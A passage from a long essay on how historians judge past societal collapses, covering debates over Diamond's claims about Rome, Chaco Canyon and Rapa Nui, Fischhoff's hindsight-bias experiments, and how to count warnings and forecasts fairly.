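They then say that "similar collapsing processes" occurred in the other three cases. They give no separate reference for Rome. For the Norse, they refer to the culture of "Greenland-Iceland", although Icelandic society survived. They cite a 2012 paper by Dugmore and colleagues, who argued that the Norse had adapted successfully to the Arctic and that climate was only part of the reason their settlements ended.

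One of the two papers cited for Easter Island, by DiNapoli, Crema, Lipo and others, has the words "population resilience on Rapa Nui" in its title. Lipo had also co-written the chapter in *Questioning Collapse* arguing that deforestation did not cause a population collapse on the island. A reader who saw only the reference number would assume that the paper supported the claim it was cited for.

Peñuelas and Nogué do add that collapses rarely have a single cause, and they mention Maya states that lasted until the Spanish conquest and cite Middleton. But authors and readers scrutinize a list of examples less than the argument it illustrates. Haldon and colleagues found a similar list, including Rome, the Maya and Easter Island, in a 2007 book. They complain that old ideas become "myths or memes" among people who do not follow the specialist research.

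Rankin's team suggest some reasons why specialists also keep old explanations. Often nobody has collected the data needed to test them. Researchers may rely on climate records from the wider region, which cannot show what happened at a particular site. Few archaeologists have the training to study both the ruins and the soil beneath them.

A reader can check a list like this by looking up the source for each name and seeing whether its conclusion matches the sentence that cites it. Often the title or abstract is enough.

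### Did people lose much, or mostly carry on?

Specialists who agree about the dates may still disagree about whether to emphasise what people lost or what they kept. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse*, wanted to show that many people survived these crises and that some flourished under new political arrangements. In their reply with other contributors, they call it a persistent error to confuse profound social change with extinction.

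Diamond reviewed the book *Questioning Collapse*, a critique of his own *Collapse*, in *Nature* in February 2010. A review on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse* (2010), quotes his objection that it makes no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if everyone in it ends up dead. He thought the same of a society that loses most of its people, or goes without writing, a state and great art for centuries. He argued that even where survivors eventually rebuild, the first loss is big enough to count as a collapse and deserves study. According to iMediaEthics' *Jared Diamond reviews book about himself in Nature (Journal)* (2010), his review identified him as the author of *Collapse* but did not make clear that the book under review was a critique of it.

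Savage Minds finds the critics more persuasive overall but says the two sides were partly talking past each other. That seems right, because Diamond's objection works well for an abandoned Maya city, and McAnany and Yoffee's point for the Maya as a people. A disagreement like this may disappear once both sides say which group they mean and over what period.

Other disagreements are about facts, and neither side was always right. Diamond complained that the critics offered no explanation of their own, but several of them blamed conquest and colonial rule. The critics were too quick to dismiss his claim that the inhabitants of Chaco Canyon, in New Mexico, had deforested it. McAnany and colleagues answered that the canyon had never had a lush forest, only scattered piñon pines and junipers, and that builders had always brought in their timber from elsewhere.

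*Ecosystem impacts by the Ancestral Puebloans of Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, USA*, a later study, found from pollen and plant remains in ancient packrat nests that those same trees had formed an extensive woodland. The woodland shrank drastically up to about 1100. The climate was fairly wet during much of that time, so Diamond was probably right that people had cleared local woodland. His critics were right about what kind of trees grew there. The study does not show that losing the trees caused the society to collapse.

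There is a similar dispute over Rome. Haldon and colleagues, including Middleton, accept that cities fell and that armies massacred people, but argue that such events affected few places at any one time. Most people in the late Roman world carried on as usual, and most of those alive when the western empire had faded away had never known it at full strength. Haldon and colleagues also point out that the most dramatic accounts come from a tiny elite.

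In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Ward-Perkins argued instead from ordinary objects, such as pottery and roof tiles, that living standards fell sharply in much of the West. In Roman times, even fairly poor households had well-made pots. After Roman rule ended in Britain, potters there stopped using the wheel for centuries. This evidence is hard to dismiss as the complaint of an aristocrat who had lost his estates. It counts against the view that life went on much as before under new rulers, but it doesn't show how many people died, and a farmer with worse pots may have paid less tax.

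The two arguments are more compatible than they look. A change can be too slow for any one generation to notice and still leave people much poorer than their great-grandparents. Even Middleton sees, as Degroot does, that a loose idea of resilience can include collapses.

An emphasis on continuity can also hide what was new. Sánchez-Morales and colleagues describe the wetland settlement they studied as an example of persistence, and people had farmed the surrounding fields for about a thousand years. But the main platform was new, built after the Classic cities had fallen by people who may have been local farmers or newcomers from the abandoned hills. They cleared the ground with fire, raised the platform above the wet soil, and held up their buildings with hardwood posts.

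## Judging whether the decline could have been seen at the time

Specialists can work out what happened at Angkor or Cahokia without settling whether anyone there should have expected it. Writers who cite a collapse as a warning often assume that someone should have, because a society that ignored clear signs makes a better lesson than one that had bad luck. Hindsight bias directly affects this judgment about what people could have seen at the time.

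### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments on hindsight bias are in Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that few of them would know, between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In 1814 the British governor-general of India sent an army against the Gurkhas, who had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their way of fighting. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

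One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the conflict ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been. In one version of the experiment, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

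| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students found support in the same passage for whichever ending they had read. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with other students and three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, knowing an outcome made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The 23-point increase for a British victory was the largest of the 24. Only 2.1% of the students who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

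Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio, which divides the odds given by students who knew the outcome by the odds given by students who did not. The ratio averaged 1.96, so reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. The ratio was higher for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which would make hindsight a bigger problem when judging a surprising collapse. But part of that pattern may come from the arithmetic, because if the estimate from students who did not know the outcome is low by chance, the ratio comes out high.

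The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated how important each fact in the passage was in determining the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read that the British had won gave the officers' hard-earned caution 5.8, compared with 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 from those who read no ending. The first group presumably thought the officers won because they had learned from their defeats. Other differences are harder to explain. The same group rated the small size of the Gurkha army as less important (4.4) than students who read no ending did (6.0), although a small army seems a good reason for losing. The groups were small, so any one rating may be a fluke, but the pattern of ratings depended on the ending in all four stories, which is a more reliable finding.

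Fischhoff then tested whether people could set the ending aside by asking 80 more students to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who had not known it, which was not significantly better than 10.8. In the Gurkha story, however, students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a 30% chance, against 29% from those who had not known of it, and two of the other endings seemed slightly less likely than before. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

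His third experiment is the closest to what a historian does. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered. Knowing the ending raised the students' guesses by 8.7 points, so they were crediting those people with some of their own hindsight.

Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A courtier's memoir claiming that he always knew the dynasty was doomed is therefore weak evidence that he did, even if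 he was honest.

Some increase in the estimate can be reasonable, because an outcome is also evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two of each colour, the chance that the next will be blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimated chance that the sixth will be blue should rise a little (to 57%, if every mixture was equally likely at the start). Similarly, the fall of the Western Roman Empire is some evidence that such empires were more fragile than they looked, so a historian may fairly conclude that the empire was in more danger in 400 than its people thought. But people in 400 did not have that evidence, so the historian cannot blame them for a lower estimate.

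People can learn from an outcome and misjudge their earlier views at the same time. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis and colleagues, people who learned some correct values remembered their old guesses as closer to the truth than they had been. They also made better guesses about things they had not yet judged. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes this study and sets out to repeat it.

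### How large the effect is, and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), described the effect as small. Its average correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the later estimate.

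Hindsight bias is probably weaker than average when people judge collapses. Guilbault and colleagues found that it was weaker for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and weaker for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although combining all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024. That study has a very similar title to Seda's and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe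 the same data. The evidence for hindsight bias does not depend on one experiment, but these results are a good reason not to treat Fischhoff's figures as fixed.

Knowing an outcome can also affect predictions about the future. Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment on this by Slovic and Fischhoff, and FORRT records an effect of 0.40 among 608 people. So a reader who thinks Rome's fall was easy to predict may become too confident about predicting the next collapse.

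In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. Psychologists usually suggest explaining how another outcome could have occurred. Fischhoff's account gives some reason to expect this to work, since he thinks people fit the outcome into everything else they know about the case and then struggle to imagine any other. He compares working backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost.

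In a less encouraging review, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects than other studies. An average over many different remedies could hide one that works, but writing a paragraph about how Rome might have survived may not help a writer see the situation as people did in 400. The exercise is still worth doing, because a writer who cannot think of any other outcome has probably not understood the situation.

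### From students to historians

The figures from students who spent half an hour on a short passage may not apply to historians who spend years in an archive, because Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias. But some historians have complained of the same tendency in their own field. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney, who thought historians make the existing order look inevitable by giving prominence to the forces that won. A historian's estimate is also harder to check than a student's. Fischhoff asks who could disprove a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s.

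According to the philosopher Arthur Danto, some true descriptions of an event are available only afterwards. People in 476 could see that an emperor had lost his throne, but they could not yet know that he was the last in the west, because that depended on what happened next. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not say which events future historians would consider significant, because their judgement will depend on events that have not yet taken place.

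The argument is stronger about knowledge than about forecasting. A well-informed Roman in 476 could have guessed, perhaps for good reasons, that no western emperor would follow. How often people guess correctly is an empirical question, and Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, found a clever way to study it.

The researchers studied 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them for an official collection of important documents. To estimate how important each cable had seemed when it was written, the researchers used 22 kinds of marking, such as its level of secrecy and whether it needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. As a rough imitation of Danto's chronicler, they also trained a computer model to predict the historians' choices from the text and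 markings of the cables from 1973 to 1978. They then tested both methods on the cables from 1979.

| | Diplomats' markings | Computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and historians later chose it | 17 | 27 |
| Picked, but historians did not choose it | 753 | 173 |
| Not picked, but historians chose it | 151 | 141 |

A cable flagged by the markings was over 40 times as likely as an average cable to end up in the collection. But important cables were so rare that historians still left out 98% of the flagged cables. The markings also missed nine-tenths of the cables that historians included.

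The model did better, partly because it could learn from the content. The table may understate its performance, since 83 of its 173 apparent mistakes were about the same subjects as its successes. But it learned from choices that historians made decades later, which nobody could have done in 1979. Even so, it gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about the department's policy of not hiring gay people, which historians now see as part of an important change.

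Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right, but their study does not quite test whether a decline is visible at the time. Officials marked a cable "secret" to show how it should be handled, not to predict what historians would want. Two modern historians decided how much weight to give each marking. Historians also choose only a few cables about any one event. Of the ten cables with the highest scores from the markings, eight concerned major matters such as the Iranian Revolution and the civil war in El Salvador. Diplomats could evidently recognise some very large events as they happened, which is easier than predicting them.

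### Making a forecast with a fixed date

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so changing how they reach the judgement makes more sense. A researcher can choose a date before the outcome and ask what forecast a well-informed person should have made then.

Angkor is a useful example because its decline was slow. The citadel's moat was visibly overgrown by 1400, but in 1300 nobody could have known that the monument inscription of 1295 would be the last of its kind. A writer who says that the Khmer should have seen the end coming needs to say when. An early date is a better test of foresight because the decline is easier to see later, though by then there may be less that anyone can do about it.

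After fixing the date, the researcher should use only evidence that was available to people at the time. This rules out some of the best modern evidence, such as a graph of pollen from the mud of the moat. It also leaves gaps, because a courtier in 1350 would have known which families had left and how much rice was in the stores, and archaeologists may never learn either. The researcher can therefore underestimate what people knew as well as overestimate it.

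The researcher then lists the rival forecasts that someone in 1350 could have made: the court would soon leave for good, a strong king would bring people back, or Angkor would carry on as a smaller capital. Each forecast needs the best reasons available at the time and a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This makes explaining how another outcome could have occurred more disciplined, because a writer who gives 90% to the actual outcome has to defend giving only 10% to all the others combined.

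Historians can test their explanations in a similar way by predicting what undiscovered evidence will show. *Predicting The Past* (2026) calls such predictions retrodictions and gives an example about Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian had concluded that the debts stopped being an issue in 1940, when Churchill and Roosevelt formed a close relationship. Because he had no direct evidence, his conclusion was in effect a prediction about what the archives would show. Documents from both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts continued to cause tension for decades.

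Another option is to hide the ending from the reader. A researcher could write short, anonymous descriptions of 20 societies, half of which later collapsed, as they stood 50 years before the known outcome, and ask specialists in other periods to pick out the ones that fell. If the specialists got about half right, the signs were probably not clear, at least in the evidence that survives. The researcher knows the endings, though, and may choose details to match, so it would be safer to decide in advance which details to report for every society.

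### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

The last step is to count the warnings, including those that were not followed by a collapse. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to expect the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, it is mixed in with many others that point to different dangers or to none.

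An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 5% of generations end in collapse. Somebody gives a public warning of disaster before 80% of the collapses, but people also give such warnings in 60% of the other generations. In 1,000 generations, the numbers would be:

| | Collapse | No collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 570 | 610 |
| No warning | 10 | 380 | 390 |

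In this example, 40 of the 50 generations that collapsed had heard a warning, so a historian who studies only those 50 may wonder why nobody listened. But 610 generations heard a warning, and only 6.6% of them collapsed, compared with 5% of all generations. Of the 390 that heard no warning, 10 collapsed, or 2.6%. The absence of a warning therefore changes the estimated risk more than a warning does.

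People may still have been wrong to ignore the warnings. A precaution that is sure to prevent a collapse is worth taking in every generation, with or without a warning, if it costs less than 2.6% of what the collapse would destroy. If it costs more than 6.6%, it is not worth taking even after a warning. The warning should change the decision only when the cost is between these figures. A critic who calls a past government foolish therefore needs to know what the precaution would have cost.

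A specific warning can also be more informative than a general complaint. Suppose a treasurer calculated that the state would be unable to pay its army within two years. If, in the same 1,000 generations, such a warning came before 15 of the 50 collapses and in only 19 of the other 950 generations, the risk of collapse after it would be 15 in 34, or 44%. A government that ignored it would be much harder to excuse. But the researcher has to decide what makes a warning specific before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, warnings that came true will seem more specific than those that didn't.

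The count can also undervalue good warnings. If a government heeds a warning and prevents a collapse, the warning counts as a false alarm in the table. Suppose this happened in 60 of the 570 apparent false alarms. Then 100 of the 610 generations that heard a warning, or 16%, were heading for collapse. Tokugawa Japan's controls on logging may be a real example, if the forests would otherwise have run out. A researcher counting such cases needs evidence that the danger was real and that the response made the difference, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster.

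Some warnings are hard to classify as failures. Kemp mentions a 1920s essay in which Winston Churchill warned that humanity had become able to exterminate itself. It has not done so, but Churchill was describing a new capability and gave no deadline. A researcher could exclude such warnings or set a time limit for all of them, provided the same rule applies to warnings that came true.

Modern forecasters have far more data than any ancient official had, yet they still struggle to predict rare events. Mueller and Rauh (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, identify the start of conflict in previously peaceful countries as a key problem for conflict prevention. Forecasters can treat an ongoing war as an obvious sign of more fighting to come, but they have no such obvious sign in a country that has been at peace for decades.

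### Did anyone foresee the great collapses?

Kemp writes of Han China, Rome and the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean that, as far as anyone can tell, "no one living at the time anticipated the demise of these empires". People knew about particular famines and sacked cities, but probably not that they were living through a collapse. He adds that a collapse may be invisible until it is over.

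A single forecast written before the collapse could disprove Kemp's view that people at the time did not foresee it, but the lack of one proves little unless such a text would have survived. The clay tablets from the palaces of Mycenaean Greece are mostly accounts of goods and workers, so they would not contain a forecast even if every scribe expected a collapse. The letters from Ugarit, a Syrian port destroyed soon after 1200 BC, are more helpful. In one, the king reports that enemies have come by ship and burned his towns. This fits Kemp's view quite well, because the king describes an attack and does not mention the end of a network of states.

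Whether people could have foreseen the end of Han China's ruling dynasty depends on the date. Kemp describes a small uprising that led to the capture of the capital within five years, and treats this as the end of the dynasty. But the last Han emperor gave up his throne only in 220, about thirty years after the capital fell. By 210, an observer could easily have concluded that the dynasty was finished. In a story set before the uprising, from Chen Shou's *Records of the Three Kingdoms*, an official named Qiao Xuan tells the young Cao Cao, a future warlord, that the world is about to fall into disorder. The story may be true, but Chen was writing after the dynasty had ended, when such stories were easy to remember or invent. Disorder is also a vaguer prediction than the end of a dynasty.

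Rome has a much better candidate for a prediction made in advance. The scholar Varro, who died in 27 BC, recorded one by Vettius, an augur, whose job was to interpret the behaviour of birds. According to legend, Romulus saw twelve vultures when he founded the city. Vettius argued that since Rome had survived 120 years, it would last for 1,200. Counted from the traditional founding date of 753 BC, that period ends in AD 448, only 28 years before the last western emperor lost his throne.

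Taken literally, this prediction contradicts Kemp's claim, but it doesn't count as foresight, because the number of vultures in a legend has no connection with the strength of an empire. People must have made many predictions about Rome over several centuries, and one of them was likely to fall near the right date. A correct forecast counts as evidence of a visible decline only if the forecaster had a reason that someone else at the time could have checked.

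If every age has its doomsayers, as Kemp himself writes a few pages later, the ages that ended in collapse presumably had them too. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody is known to have given good reasons, well before one of these collapses, for expecting it at roughly the time it came. Even that claim would need a careful search of the surviving Roman and Chinese writers, who mainly record the opinions of educated men.

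*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) offers one explanation of why good reasons might be scarce. In its mathematical model, groups within a state repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or rebel. Those that cooperate pool their resources, and the powerful take a larger share, so inequality grows. Rebels suffer losses but become more powerful afterwards. For a long time a weak group may rebel now and then without much effect. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. By then so many groups are weak that one rebellion makes the next worthwhile, and the state breaks up suddenly.

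If real states worked like this, an observer could easily misjudge them. Small revolts would be frequent false alarms, while foreign conquests and lavish building would look like signs of health. But in the basic model, collapse comes at fairly regular intervals, and someone who could measure how power was shared might see it approaching. The model's results follow from its assumptions and do not establish that any real empire fell this way. Lawson and Oak illustrate it with cases that fit, from Egypt to the Mongols, so their examples have the same selection problem as a book about collapses.

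### Declines that people noticed

Hindsight bias makes modern judgements about whether a decline was visible less reliable, but it does not show that the decline was invisible. Halving the odds is a rough correction, based on Fischhoff's average likelihood ratio. If a reader thinks that an informed Roman in 470 should have put the chance of the western empire's end at 90%, this correction lowers it to about 82%, which is still high. It lowers 50% to 33%. The ratio comes from students reading about other events, so these figures are only an illustration.

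Some people noticed that things were getting worse. In 458 the western emperor Majorian passed a law to stop people from stripping Rome's old public buildings for their stone. The law shows that he knew the city was decaying and thought he could do something about it, but not that he expected the western empire to be gone within twenty years.

Where nobody left written records, people's actions may be the only evidence of what they expected. Kemp describes early signs of trouble at Cahokia. People abandoned a farming complex that had supplied the city with grain, built a palisade around the central settlement and began to leave. Whoever ordered the palisade presumably feared an attack. Each family that left must have expected to do better elsewhere, though its reasons may have had nothing to do with the city's future. Such actions need the same test as written warnings, because other towns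 may have built palisades and gone on to prosper.

Someone who saw a decline might also have been unable or unwilling to stop it. A farmer might know that the soil was getting thinner and have no other land. A provincial governor like Ankhtifi might see the central government weakening and welcome it. People often ask what the Easter Islander who cut down the last tree was thinking. They are assuming that one person could both see the whole decline and do something about it.

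## All the steps applied to Rapa Nui

The question about the last tree comes from Jared Diamond, who has asked it several times. *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* (Kloor, 2014) collects what Diamond wrote and said about Rapa Nui between 1994 and 2005. In Diamond's account, Polynesian settlers found a forested island where the world's largest species of palm grew. Over generations, they cut down the forest to make canoes, burn as firewood, and move and raise their stone statues, the moai. Once the trees were gone, they had no canoes, could raise no more statues, and had nothing to protect the soil from erosion. In a 2003 lecture, Diamond said the society then collapsed in "an epidemic of cannibalism that left 90 percent of the islanders dead". In *Collapse*, he called the island's history "as close as we can get to a 'pure' ecological collapse".

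The warning would be powerful even without the cannibalism. But it requires that the population crashed because the forest had gone, and that it crashed before the Dutch sailor Jacob Roggeveen landed in 1722. European violence and disease could explain a later crash just as well.

Diamond is more cautious in a later summary of his book. He writes that a purely environmental explanation would not be enough even for Easter Island, because one must also explain what stopped the islanders from solving their problems. He adds that nobody understands what happened to people in the final phase of even the best-studied collapses, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 90% dead.

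### Deforestation and collapse are separate claims

Specialists on both sides agree that the island lost its forest. Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) reports an estimate that about 15 million palms grew there before people arrived around 1200. The Europeans who came in 1722 saw grass, shrubs and a few isolated trees.

Specialists disagree about whether Rapa Nui's population crashed. A photograph of statues on a bare hillside is good evidence that the trees are gone, but readers can easily take it as evidence that the people died too. Rapa Nui therefore supports the possibility claim that a small population without metal tools can lose nearly all its trees. To support Diamond's mechanism claim, a writer also has to show that the islanders lost something they could not replace, that many of them died, and that this happened in the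 right order.

The island may also have had a political collapse. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) describes a shift around 1500 from the society that built the moai to one with a simpler hierarchy and a new religion centred on a "birdman". That shift could have happened without anybody starving, and it would be a much milder warning than Diamond's.

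### Why this island became the favourite example

Rapa Nui passes every filter that makes a collapse famous. Its people left hundreds of giant statues, which last well and look mysterious. The island is also tiny and remote, measuring 23 kilometres at its longest point and lying 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land (Marshall, 2026, *What really happened on Easter Island?*).

The island's isolation makes it easy to use as a warning because the islanders, like the population of the Earth, had no neighbours to supply food or take them in. The archaeologist Paul Bahn and the palaeoecologist John Flenley called their 1992 book *Easter Island, Earth Island*, and Diamond wrote in 1995 that the island was "Earth writ small". Diamond also has a scientific reason for choosing it, since researchers can study a self-inflicted decline there without untangling the influence of neighbours.

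That is a good reason to study the island, but its world was not completely closed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) found that about 10% of the islanders' ancestry was Native American and dated the contact to between about 1250 and 1430. One such meeting would still leave the islanders very isolated for most of their history. The bigger problem for comparing the island to a planet is that the worst documented disaster on Rapa Nui came from outside, when Peruvian slave raiders arrived by ship, and a planet has no equivalent of such raiders.

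Other writers now draw the opposite lesson from the same ruins. *Rapa Nui’s Ruin Wasn’t ‘Ecocide.’ Stop Blaming The Victims* (Eyre, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that colonisers "wiped out the population" and then convinced the world that the islanders had done it to themselves. This account has better evidence than the cannibalism story, but it is also exaggerated, since some islanders survived and their descendants live there today. A third group presents the island as a model of resilience. The island's fame doesn't help us choose between these accounts, because it would be just as photogenic whichever was true.

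### What the other Pacific islands can show

Diamond did look for a comparison set. Rolett and Diamond (2004), in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, studied 81 sites on 69 islands. They scored the state of the forest at each site when Europeans arrived and compared the scores with nine environmental features. They scored deforestation separately from forest replacement, in which people plant useful trees where wild ones grew. One or both outcomes tended to be less severe on islands with the features in the left-hand column and more severe on islands with those in the right-hand column.

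| Less forest loss or replacement | More forest loss or replacement |
|---|---|
| More rain | Further from the equator |
| Higher ground | Older |
| Larger area | More isolated |
| More volcanic ash | |
| More dust blown from Asia | |
| More makatea (sharp, raised coral reef) | |

Most of these features affect how fast trees grow back. Ash and dust replace nutrients that rain washes out of old soils, and trees grow more slowly on cooler islands. Makatea is hard to walk on and holds little soil, so people tend to leave it alone.

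RNZ's *Deforestation played greater part in downfall of Easter Island culture* (2004) reported that Rapa Nui's conditions ranked third lowest of the 69 islands. According to University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific*, the model identified Necker, Nihoa and Easter as the most vulnerable islands, and all three had lost their forests completely. *Environmentally Determined Deforestation* (2004), a blog post quoting the announcement, includes the conclusion that Easter collapsed less because its people were improvident than because its environment was fragile. Six months earlier, in the book review *Twilight at Easter*, Diamond (2004) had asked why the islanders were "so foolish as to cut down all their trees". His own statistics suggest that they may have been no more foolish than other Polynesians and simply had less rain.

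Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands*, retested the results at 80 locations on 67 islands. They were concerned that neighbouring or related peoples might treat their forests alike, so that the islands would not be independent cases. After allowing for this, they still found that rainfall was the strongest predictor of deforestation. Elevation, isolation, latitude and moderate ash also still predicted it, and together with rainfall they accounted for about 69% of the variation. Island area, age, dust and makatea no longer clearly predicted deforestation. Places that relied on irrigation had lost more forest. This surprised the team, because irrigated fields yield more food from less land, but the extra food may have supported more people, who then cleared more trees.

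Both studies measured what happened to forests but not what happened to people. In their summary, Rolett and Diamond contrast societies that contributed to their own collapse by massive deforestation, such as those of Easter Island and Mangareva, with others that "retained forest cover and survived". This leaves out the societies that lost their forest and survived, and any that kept it and collapsed, so it cannot show whether losing the forest raised the risk of collapse. RNZ nevertheless summed up the research by saying the islanders "brought about their own doom by cutting down all the trees".

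Someone could fill the gap by scoring population loss on each of the 69 islands, using evidence other than the state of its trees. Necker and Nihoa would probably count in Diamond's favour, because both had lost their people by the time Europeans arrived. But each is smaller than a square kilometre, while Rapa Nui covers 164, and people might have left such small islands whatever happened to the trees. Rapa Nui would be one of the hardest to score. For now, the comparison explains quite well why Rapa Nui lost its forest but gives no base rate for collapse.

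### What destroyed the palms

Polynesian settlers brought rats, for which palm nuts are good food. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, Hunt and Lipo (2025) combined evidence from animal remains with an ecological model. In the model, a single pair of rats could have more than 11 million descendants in less than 50 years, and the palms could not replace themselves if rats ate 95% of the seeds. Hunt and Lipo concluded that rats and human clearing together caused the loss of the palms. A news release from Binghamton University, where Lipo works, goes a little further and suggests that rats may have played the greater role.

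The model shows what rats could have done, which is weaker than evidence of what they did. Rats can stop a forest from regrowing, but they don't fell mature palms. Diamond cites Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, who found evidence of widespread felling and burning long before Europeans arrived. Polynesians also took rats to islands that kept much of their forest, so rats alone cannot explain why Rapa Nui lost nearly all of its own.

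A rough calculation suggests how the two explanations fit together. If 15 million palms disappeared evenly over 500 years, the island lost 30,000 a year, or about ten for each person in a population of 3,000. People with stone tools and fire could cause that loss if few young palms replaced the old ones, and rats would explain why so few did.

Climate may have played a part too. SMU's *Land use, fire, and climate contributed to deforestation on the Pacific Islands* describes research on islands further west, which people settled about 3,000 years ago, and attributes forest loss there to climate as well as farming. For Rapa Nui, the climate scientist Redmond Stein and his team recently measured hydrogen in the wax of ancient leaves, which preserves a trace of the rainwater the plants took up. In an interview in SciTechDaily's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2026), Stein estimates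 that annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimetres from about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century. This was a severe drought, since the modern average is only about 1,250 millimetres a year.

If the drought was that bad, Rapa Nui is no longer a "pure" case of self-inflicted damage, even if a collapse did follow. The settlers still started the damage by bringing rats and clearing land for crops. But a story about people who didn't foresee that rats would eat the palm nuts has a different lesson from one about people who sacrificed a forest for their statues.

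### What the islanders lost with the forest

Diamond next argues that without trees the islanders lost their canoes and their soil. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues agree that a shortage of wood ended long voyages. Marshall, however, quotes Lipo's view that the palms were "big, floppy things" and no use for canoes. The archaeologist Annette Kühlem also told Marshall that the island lacked the large hardwoods Polynesians used for ocean-going craft. If Lipo and Kühlem are right, the settlers were largely stranded from the start, whether or not they felled the palms.

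The islanders also kept getting food from the sea. In *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, Jarman, Larsen and colleagues (2017) interpreted chemical traces of the islanders' diet as a sign that people had adapted to a changing environment. Another team that later dated bones from the island assumed that half the carbon in them came from seafood.

Soil damage is a better argument for Diamond. Lima and colleagues cite evidence of widespread erosion between 1200 and 1650, and they mention the loss of fresh water and nutrients that the forest had helped to retain. But they add that after 1300 the islanders laid stones over their fields, which sheltered the soil from wind, kept it moist and helped stop the erosion. Critics of the collapse story argue that clearing the palms was a net gain, because it made room for crops and nobody has shown that palms were an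 important food. The soil was probably damaged, but no one has shown that the damage was bad enough to cause a famine.

### Where the figure of a crash came from

European visitors in the eighteenth century estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived on Rapa Nui. People who argue that the population crashed have put the earlier peak at about 15,000, which would mean a loss of 80% to 90%. With no count from that time, they based the figure partly on a sense that a few thousand people on poor land could not have made so many statues, and partly on calculations of how much food the island could grow.

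Estimates of how many people Rapa Nui could feed depend heavily on their assumptions. Cedric Puleston and his colleagues estimated a maximum of about 3,500 people if the soil held little usable nitrogen, and about 17,500 if it held a lot. If the lower figure is right, the island had roughly as many people as it could feed when Europeans arrived, and there is no decline to explain. The higher figure implies a large decline before they arrived only if the population had actually reached it.

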